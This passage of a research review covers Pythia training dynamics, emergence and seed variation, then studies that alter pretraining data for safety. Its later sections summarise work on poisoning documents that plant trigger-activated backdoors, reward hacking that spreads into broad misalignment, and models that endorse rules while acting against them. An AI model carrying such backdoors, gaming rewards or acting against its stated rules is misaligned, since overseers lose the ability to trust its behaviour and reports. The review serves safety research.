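In the 1B model, the loss on recited text separated from the controls by step 256 and the loss on recollected text by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers conclude that much of memorization happens very early, but this is doubtful for recollected text. By step 1,000 the model had trained on about 1% of the deduplicated data, so a text with five copies had only a 5% chance of having appeared at all. The model therefore cannot have memorized most of these sequences from their own copies by then. They were probably easier to predict from the start, or had near-copies that the count missed.

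The alignment between training updates and the direction that lowers a sequence's loss suggests why recited text needs repetition. For a recited sequence's own update, this alignment was 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.25 for recollected text and 0.18 for the controls. But from step 256 onwards, updates from other training data were negatively aligned with recited text and kept pushing its loss back up, while their alignment with recollected text was close to zero. Eichin and colleagues infer that training keeps overwriting recited passages, so the model retains them only if they are repeated often, while recollected passages are stored in directions that other training doesn't disturb.

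*Hubble*'s timing runs support the first half of this, since memorization of heavily repeated passages declined once the copies stopped. The second half is weaker because other training had almost no effect on either recollected text or the rare control sequences, which the model did not memorize, so that lack of effect cannot distinguish the two.

The measurements also improved early predictions of memorization. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only a sequence's loss identified memorized sequences with 84.4% accuracy in the 1B model and 77.3% in the 6.9B model. Adding the new measurements raised accuracy to 90.6% and 88.3%, or 8 and 14 more correct answers out of 128 sequences. Half of these sequences were memorized, compared with between 1% and 2% of real training sequences, so a developer screening real training data would get far more false alarms.

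In another test, the researchers set to zero the weights that had contributed most to memorization. In the 1B model, zeroing about two in every 100,000 weights outside the input embeddings (which represent individual tokens) stopped the model from reproducing any of the sampled sequences. Loss on the controls changed by less than 0.1. Because the researchers had chosen the weights using the same sequences, this does not show that the model would also lose other memorized text.

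Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce between 10% and 20% of the sequences in EleutherAI's published lists of memorized text. Usually only a few tokens differed, and they suspect that small numerical differences between machines were the cause. A change of hardware can evidently change whether a text counts as memorized under exact extraction. The earlier doubt about the 2.8B model's training data also applies to their results.

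The missing optimizer states are a larger limitation. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, but according to the paper, Pythia's intermediate checkpoints don't include them. Eichin and colleagues estimated the average of the squares from 256 other sequences and left out the average of the gradients, known as momentum. With Pythia's settings, the current batch has only 10% of the weight in the momentum that drives each update, and earlier batches have the rest. Leaving out momentum should matter most for the measured effect of other training data, which is the basis for the explanation of recited text. Repeating the analysis on Hubble, which has both optimizer states and random copy counts, would test that explanation better.

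## How abilities appear over training, and how far runs agree

The studies so far mostly follow particular texts through training. Researchers also use Pythia's checkpoints to find when a model acquires a general ability, such as matching a verb to its subject, and what changes inside the model at that time. Reports that abilities emerge suddenly are disputed because some of the jumps may come from how researchers score the model.

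### Jumps in the score and jumps in the model

Here is an invented multiple-choice question put to a model at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 20% | 26% | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of the right answer rises by six points at each checkpoint, but the score goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. If the questions in a benchmark are all about equally hard, the average score will jump too. With many checkpoints, a researcher can plot the probability itself. If the probability also jumps, the change is in the model and not just in the score.

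How sudden a rise looks also depends on the scale of the plot. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested Pythia-1B on pairs of sentences, only one of which has a verb that agrees with its subject. Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. This rise looks vertical on a plot of the whole run because it takes up only 1.3% of training. But the total number of training tokens grew about thirtyfold in that time, and Pythia's checkpoints at steps 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000 show the stages of the rise. A smaller bend at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned some cases, such as irregular plurals, before harder ones with a distracting clause.

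Changes inside a model can also begin before its outputs improve. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for such changes in the 410M and 1B models, using 12 concepts such as part of speech. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a concept off the model's activations. A probe's weights also pick out the directions in the activations that encode the concept. The researchers then measured how strongly the loss responds to changes along those directions:

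engagement = log₂(share of the squared gradient in the concept's directions / share expected for random directions).

Activations in Pythia-1B have 2,048 dimensions, so a concept that takes up 16 of them would get 1/128 of the squared gradient by chance. If it gets 4/128, its engagement is 2. Concept Energy is the concept's engagement minus that of a control probe trained on random labels.

Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410M model and 9 of the 12 in the 1B model. For subject-verb agreement, it also peaked before the steepest improvement in the model's own choices. Training seems to act on a concept some time before a test detects it. However, the method is somewhat biased toward this result because it compares the earliest clear peak of one curve with the steepest rise of the other, and a curve with several peaks is likely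 to have an early one.

A smooth curve can mislead in the opposite way. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite a finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues that smooth average loss hides sudden gains in separate skills. Suppose a model learns 100 skills one after another, and each skill suddenly lowers its loss on 1% of tokens by 1. The average loss falls by only 0.01 at a time, which looks like steady progress. Kangaslahti and colleagues found the hidden gains by grouping texts whose loss changed in similar ways during training. Texts in a group could improve together by chance, so a good check would be whether they also do so in a run with another seed.

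### The term-frequency study

In the 2023 Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues asked when a model's accuracy begins to depend on how often the terms in a question occur in its training data. They gave the deduplicated models prompts such as "Q: What is 24 times 18? A:", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they compared average accuracy at a checkpoint with how often that number had occurred in the data up to that point. They also tested trivia questions, counting how often the people, places and things in each question and answer occurred together.

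The researchers report a "phase change" after step 65,000, when accuracy begins to correlate with frequency in models with at least 2.8B parameters, but largely not in smaller ones. This table shows the gap in multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of first numbers, using prompts with four worked examples.

| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
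| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Small and large models clearly differ, but it is unclear when in training the change occurs. The gap in both large models had already more than doubled by step 39,000, and in the 12B model it grew more between steps 39,000 and 65,000 than in any later interval. The result also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the end of training was only 4.0 points for the 2.8B model, compared with 42.2 points for the 12B model.

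This is a correlation, and frequent numbers may be easier to multiply for other reasons. The most frequent tenth contains just ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by, while the least frequent tenth probably contains numbers like 83 and 97. A model that learned easy problems before hard ones would show a growing gap even if frequency had no effect. Small models also get nearly all the harder problems wrong, which limits how large their gap can be, so the study may partly have measured when models learn to multiply at all. The 2.8B model also very probably trained on the standard Pile, so the frequency counts used for it may come from the wrong data.

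A causal test would raise the frequency of randomly chosen numbers and leave the others unchanged, much as Hubble's developers did with whole test questions. A correlation may be enough to predict whether a model of a given size will know some fact, which is the use Biderman and colleagues suggest. But a developer who wants to improve accuracy by adding examples needs to know the causal effect.

### Induction heads and circuits

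Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that produce an ability and check when they form. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. An attention head is a component that, at each position, selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Suppose a text mentions "Nadia Okoro" and later "Nadia" again, and each name is one token:

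1. At "Okoro", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Nadia".
2. At the second "Nadia", the induction head looks for a position with that record and finds "Okoro".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Okoro" comes next.

This works for names that never occurred in training, so it is not memorization of the training data.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed such components through Pythia's training using four simple tasks. In one, the model must continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For models up to 2.8B, they also looked for each task's circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance. To check a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with those from a misleading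 version of the prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce that answer.

In most of these models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens (about step 1,000). Heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Larger models did not learn the tasks much sooner. On the name task, the 6.9B and 12B models learned more slowly than the models from 410M to 2.8B, at about the same rate as the 160M model.

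Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them, which would explain the similar timing, since every size trained on the same data. The learning rate may also contribute. In every Pythia run, it rises to its peak over the first 1% of training, or 1,430 steps, so the heads appear while it is close to its highest. But earlier work on other models also found induction heads at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, so Pythia's schedule is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The order of the texts seems to matter little, since *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed of Pythia-14M.

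The attention heads that perform a task can change during training. In the 160M model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a different head took over. The model used the same steps for the name task throughout, and its performance stayed stable. A claim that a particular head performs a task may therefore hold for only part of training, while a description of the steps holds for longer. These results come from simple tasks in one model family, and harder tasks may allow more than one solution.

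If a component and an ability appear at about the same time in training, that does not prove the component causes the ability. Disabling the component in a finished model shows that the model uses it, but changing when it forms is a stronger test of its role in learning. According to the 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues, Angelica Chen and colleagues changed when a model developed its internal representation of syntax and confirmed that the representation led to the model's later gain in grammar.

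### Following features through training

More recent studies track much smaller units, called features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many match a recognizable pattern, such as text about magazines. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied this method to the output weights of Pythia-160M and found that a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones, while one trained across checkpoints worked throughout training.

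In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained such a shared dictionary, called a crosscoder, on 32 checkpoints of the 160M and 6.9B models. Each feature has one activation for all checkpoints but a separate vector for each, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present. Some features existed in the random starting weights. Most others began to form around step 1,000, when the vectors of existing features also turned to almost unrelated directions. Some new features appeared abruptly and others gradually, so the results don't fully support either side of the debate about emergence.

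More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads forming much earlier in smaller models. The two studies measured different things, and both could be right if the general mechanism forms early and later extends to more kinds of text.

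Features can keep changing after performance has levelled off. Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement was stable from 4 billion tokens onwards, but Bayazit and colleagues found that the features it used for the task changed. A feature for the word ending "-ists" contributed at 1 and 4 billion tokens but much less by 286 billion. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had most of its effect at the 286-billion-token checkpoint.

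Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, argue that the first 1% of training largely settles a model's basic structure. They followed features over seven checkpoints of the 160M and 410M models and found that the rate of new features fell about fortyfold in that period. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. Of these, 73% in the 160M model and 59% in the 410M model were present by step 1,000. Removing the lasting features from the 410M model raised its loss by 0.52, while removing a similar number of comparable features that had not lasted raised it by 0.14. In the 160M model the rises were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error.

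This result follows partly from the definition of a lasting feature. A feature had to be stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start, and only three of these come after step 40,000, so no late feature could qualify. The larger effect of removing the lasting features from the 410M model is harder to explain by the definition.

All these findings depend on how well the dictionaries describe the model. The position paper warns that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts can find different features, and that they give plausible-looking results even for untrained networks. Stecher and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and matched the features afterwards, so some features that seemed to appear or vanish may reflect differences between the autoencoders rather than changes in the model. Sharing one dictionary across checkpoints reduces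 this problem.

### Emergence in the twins

The standard and deduplicated twins can show little about how duplicates affect the earliest abilities. By step 1,000, a standard model has trained on about 0.6% of the Pile, so neither twin has trained on much repeated text, apart from passages with hundreds of copies. If induction heads formed at different times in the two models, the mix of sources, the data order or chance would be more likely causes than repetition.

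Comparing the twins later in training can show what happens when a model starts to reuse its data. The Pythia paper plots six benchmarks over training for both versions and marks where the deduplicated models begin their second epoch, near step 98,700. Any sudden change caused by the repeated text should appear there, and only in the deduplicated curves. Overall, Biderman and colleagues found no sign of harm.

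For a slightly finer check, the table uses their printed scores to show how accuracy on LAMBADA and ARC-Easy changed, in percentage points, between step 93,000 and the end of training. It leaves out the doubtful 2.8B pair.

| Size | LAMBADA, standard | LAMBADA, deduplicated | ARC-Easy, standard | ARC-Easy, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | −2.9 | −3.8 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 160M | −4.0 | −5.6 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
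| 410M | +1.6 | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1B | +1.3 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| 1.4B | +2.4 | +2.1 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| 6.9B | +1.6 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| 12B | +2.1 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

On LAMBADA, the deduplicated model did worse than its twin over this period at six of the seven sizes, by 0.9 points on average. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them, and ARC-Easy shows no such pattern. If the gap is real, it could mean that repeated text is slightly less useful than the new text the standard models were still getting. Only repeat runs can establish how much two runs of the same recipe differ by chance.

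### Ten seeds at five sizes

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied the repeat runs of the small Pythia models, which together with the originals give ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M. The software shuffles documents before cutting the text into sequences, so even the sequences differ between runs.

Training followed a broadly similar course in nearly every run. Scores began to differ from chance around step 1,000, and linguistic information in the models' activations rose rapidly until about step 10,000. In the paper's discussion, a heading places most learning between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but the text below it gives steps 1,000 to 10,000, which fits the measurements better. After step 10,000, benchmark accuracy fell for a time at every model size except 410M.

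Runs with similar scores often gave different answers to the same questions. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For example, two models that answer four-option questions and choose each option equally often would agree on 25% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 62.5%, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5.

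On two science benchmarks, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end. In the four-option example, a kappa of 0.5 means two models answer more than a third of the questions differently. That is still more agreement than accuracy alone would produce. If two models were each right on 52% of questions and their errors were unrelated, kappa would be about 0.13. The researchers suspect that all the models begin by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

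The researchers also compared each model with its own earlier checkpoints. Agreement between a model's answers at step 10,000 and its final answers was about 0.5, roughly the same as the agreement between the final answers of models trained with different seeds.

The published kappas compare each new run only with the original run, so an unusual original would lower all of them. At 14M and 31M, the original may have been a deduplicated model, because the downloads with those names contained deduplicated models until February 2026. If van der Wal and colleagues used those files, the kappas for these two sizes combine the effects of deduplication and seed.

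### The two runs that went wrong

Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of the weights, such as their average size, at every checkpoint, then fitted a model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this order long before their benchmark scores dropped, and later returned to earlier states.

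The number of checkpoints in each state predicted the final accuracy of the 410M runs almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but the researchers fitted this prediction to the same ten runs, and the two outliers account for much of the variation. Reliable predictions also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so this is not yet a useful early warning.

Two failures in ten runs also leave a wide 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate, roughly 3% to 56%. None of the 40 runs at the smaller sizes was a similar outlier. Pythia has only one run of each version above 410M, so we don't know whether such failures are common at those sizes.

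### What this means for single-run twins

A small difference between two single runs may be due to chance, because one run of each model can't show how much scores vary between runs. The standard errors in the Pythia tables estimate how much a score might change with different test questions, but not with a different seed. If runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty. The same problem applies to the small difference in the twins' memorization rates.

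For some abilities the variation may be much larger. The position paper cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that near the point where an ability emerges, runs with different seeds can split into groups that generalize differently. If only half the runs of a given size acquire an ability, a pair of twins can differ completely on it even if the change in data had no effect. Measures of social bias also varied a good deal across the Pythia seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences between models.

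At the small sizes, the extra seeds help show whether a difference between twins is larger than the normal variation between runs. If scores are normally distributed, the deduplicated 410M run would have to be about 2.4 standard deviations from the average of the ten standard runs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The outliers inflate the standard deviation, so the difference has to be larger to reach that level. The extra runs used only the standard data, so this test assumes that deduplicated runs vary by the same amount. The larger models have no comparable set of runs.

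Agreement across the eight sizes is only a partial replication, because the deduplicated models share one data order. At the end of training, the deduplicated model does better on LAMBADA at all eight sizes. If these comparisons were independent coin tosses, they would all come out the same way only once in 128 tries, or once in 64 without the 2.8B pair. But the shared order means they are not independent. If it happened to put more fiction near the end, every deduplicated model might gain on LAMBADA, which uses narrative passages.

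Training deduplicated models in several data orders would settle this for the small sizes. Going by the training times in the Pythia paper, nine more runs at 410M would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of the time for a single 12B run.

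## Changing pretraining data to test questions about alignment

Twins can also help answer questions about behaviour, such as whether a model relies on stereotypes or deceives someone in a test scenario. The researcher changes part of the training data, trains a second model on the altered data and compares how the two models behave. Most people never use a base model directly, so it matters whether a difference remains after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

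### Swapping pronouns in Pythia

In the 2023 Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in part of the pretraining data for the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models. They repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training, keeping the text otherwise the same and in the same order. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%, with the same change.

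Two tests measured gender bias. In WinoBias, the model chooses a pronoun for a person in a given occupation, and the score is the share of choices that match the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is how often the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The WinoBias score fell at all four sizes, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, mostly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Performance on LAMBADA hardly changed.

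Both tests are doubtful because they were not designed for models that generate text, and the researchers had to adapt them. CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable. The later study of Pythia's extra seeds suggests that the tests are unreliable.

Almost every pronoun in the altered text was also feminine. Suppose half the occupations in a test are stereotypically female. A model that always answers "she" matches the stereotype for nurses and contradicts it for carpenters, so it scores 50%, the same as a model with no gender associations. A fall towards 50% may therefore mean only that the model now prefers "she" for every occupation. The 6.9B model fell below 50%, which this preference may not fully explain. Separate scores for stereotypically male and female occupations would help show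 what changed. The experiment also tested only the base model, so it is unknown whether the change would survive post-training, or even another few billion tokens of ordinary text.

Swapping pronouns shows that the data affect the bias, but a developer also needs to know how much to change the data. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show the same proportion of women in each profession as in the real workforce. Matching that proportion in the training data does not achieve this, and no known training method does.

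### Removing dangerous biology

Filtering has a more lasting effect on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dual-use biology (research that could also help someone make a weapon) leaves a model ignorant of it. They trained models with the architecture of Pythia 6.9B on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage now usually called midtraining.

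The filter first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A classifier then checks the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones. The strictest version skips the classifier and deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in midtraining. The researchers replaced deleted documents so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

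They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Because models can often guess the answer from the wording of the options, they dropped the questions that other models could answer without the question text. In a harder version, they showed the model each option separately and took the one it gave the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

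| Filter | Multiple choice | Harder version | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, all four filtered models in the paper scored between 24.4% and 26.8%, so the effect of filtering is clearly larger than the differences between runs. The small gain in general ability is less believable because it comes mostly from LAMBADA, where one filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one and another scored about the same. Removing biology is unlikely to make a model better at finishing stories, so the seven points are probably variation between runs.

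The contrast is also broader than the title suggests. In one set of test documents that included ordinary web text, fewer than half of the documents the term list flagged were about the target topics. The filtered models were therefore trained without a good deal of harmless biology text too.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training would undo the filtering, though they did not turn these models into assistants. They trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still resisted learning from it better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal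 activity on dangerous topics.

Filtering does not help when the information is in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given an abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when further training was combined with an abstract in the prompt. Adding false biology documents during midtraining had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

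As a reference for testing unlearning methods, these models are less exact than Hubble's standard models, because the filter removed so much else.

### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text containing insults and hate speech to pretraining data instead of filtering it out. They trained 1B models with the OLMo architecture on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from the online forum 4chan, which made up as much as 25% of the data. The totals ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, with two seeds for each mixture.

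They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Steering shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes, without changing its weights. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, assigned by an automatic classifier, on two sets of prompts.

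| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The base model trained on 4chan is more toxic than the clean base model, but it is less toxic when both models receive the same treatment, whichever treatment is used. Comparing only the base models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the data. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with enough examples of toxicity represents it separately from other concepts, so that training or steering can suppress it without disturbing much else. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately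 from the 4chan-trained model's activations than from the clean model's.

The benefit may not come from 4chan's toxicity, because the posts are also informal conversation, which is rare in C4. A control with the same amount of polite forum text would separate the two explanations. For most treatments, the benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan data. The researchers also attacked strongly steered models with prompts optimized to produce harmful replies. The attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan-trained model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

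Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that leaving out harmful material has drawbacks. They trained four 1.7B-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One trained on only safe text. For the other three, they added refusal examples and harmful text rewritten to explain the danger, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training.

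With ordinary sampling, the model that trained only on safe text was the least safe base model, and introducing the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest ones. These middle start times also did best after instruction training. After further training on school mathematics, which can weaken a model's refusals, earlier starts did better, though 20% still did well. A model that starts later also sees less of the safety material, so this design mixes the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues trained only one model per start time in each version of the experiment, so the evidence that 20% is the best start time is weak.

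O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction that would reconcile these results with their own. Specific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular document, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to recognize and avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiments differ in many ways other than the kind of text they removed.

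### How much text it takes

A developer deciding what to filter also needs to know how little harmful text is enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied documents that an attacker plants in training data to make a model misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. The misbehaviour in their pretraining experiments was harmless, such as writing nonsense. They trained models from 600M to 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, or up to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed was roughly the same at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They ran three seeds for each of 24 configurations, which makes this the best replicated of the pretraining experiments in this section.

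This seems to conflict with *Hubble*, in which adding ordinary text diluted the memorization of inserted passages. One difference is that Hubble's comparison kept model size fixed, while the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, like that of Bordt and colleagues, increased it along with the data, and larger models learn more from each example. But Souly and colleagues also found little dilution in their smaller models when they changed only the amount of clean text. Their measure may partly explain this, because every successful attack went far beyond the threshold for success, so an attack could weaken somewhat and still count as successful.

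They resumed training the 6.9B Pythia model from the halfway point to test a second behaviour. They say Pythia supplies optimizer states, but Eichin and colleagues report that the public checkpoints lack them, so the states may have come directly from EleutherAI. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour. They did not test whether such behaviour survives realistic post-training, and they consider the earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

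### Text about misaligned AI

Training data contain a lot of writing about AI, much of it about systems that deceive their makers or escape control. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from these stories that AIs behave this way and then acts accordingly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with four 6.9B models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of midtraining data. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most text about AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

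The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. These are the shares of misaligned choices by the base models:

| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
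|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and this effect carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over.

The evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment is weaker than the paper's title implies. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% could come from models that barely tell the options apart. The filtered model's 31% is harder to explain this way and is the best evidence that existing text about AI does some harm. It also counts somewhat against the idea that filtering works only for knowledge. But the filter removed over 9% of documents, including fiction about hostile non-human characters, and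 there was only one run of each kind.

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of replies. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, much like the models trained on 4chan.

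Most of the benefit was possible without pretraining from scratch. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of base training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many tokens were spread throughout training. The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

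### The same approach in more capable models

Because late insertion works almost as well, others could try it on much stronger models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of the good examples from Tice and colleagues, one on a similar amount of the bad examples, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and similar tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It left out safety training because that could have hidden the effect of the documents.

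On the original two-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same on most tests, and both matched or beat the model trained on neither. The models did not differ significantly on average on tasks that required acting over several steps, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. That would explain why the bad examples sometimes helped, and a control trained on neutral documents about AI could test it.

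In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training overrides the effects of such documents. They invented a setting in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and midtrained models on documents describing dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximize profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 example decisions where both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

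In the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens of documents were enough to determine which motive the model followed. The charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13% and profit-seeking fell to 46%.

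Documents about rules that never came up in the example decisions moderately raised compliance with those rules, from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27B model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone applying them. In another model, the charter documents made a clear difference after supervised training on the example decisions, but very little after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

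Baines and colleagues also found that a model's statements can be inconsistent with its actions. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. When reasoning in writing, some models quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports something similar for reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Jose and Stastny added documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, then used reinforcement learning on flawed tasks until the models learned to hack. They hoped that a model that saw nothing wrong with hacking would not misbehave in other ways. The models spoke of hacking more favourably but still became broadly misaligned. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment.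 Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer a model by giving it new associations but are unreliable at replacing old ones. That would fit the ship experiments, where the whole world was invented, so the documents had nothing to replace.

### Questions that small base models cannot answer

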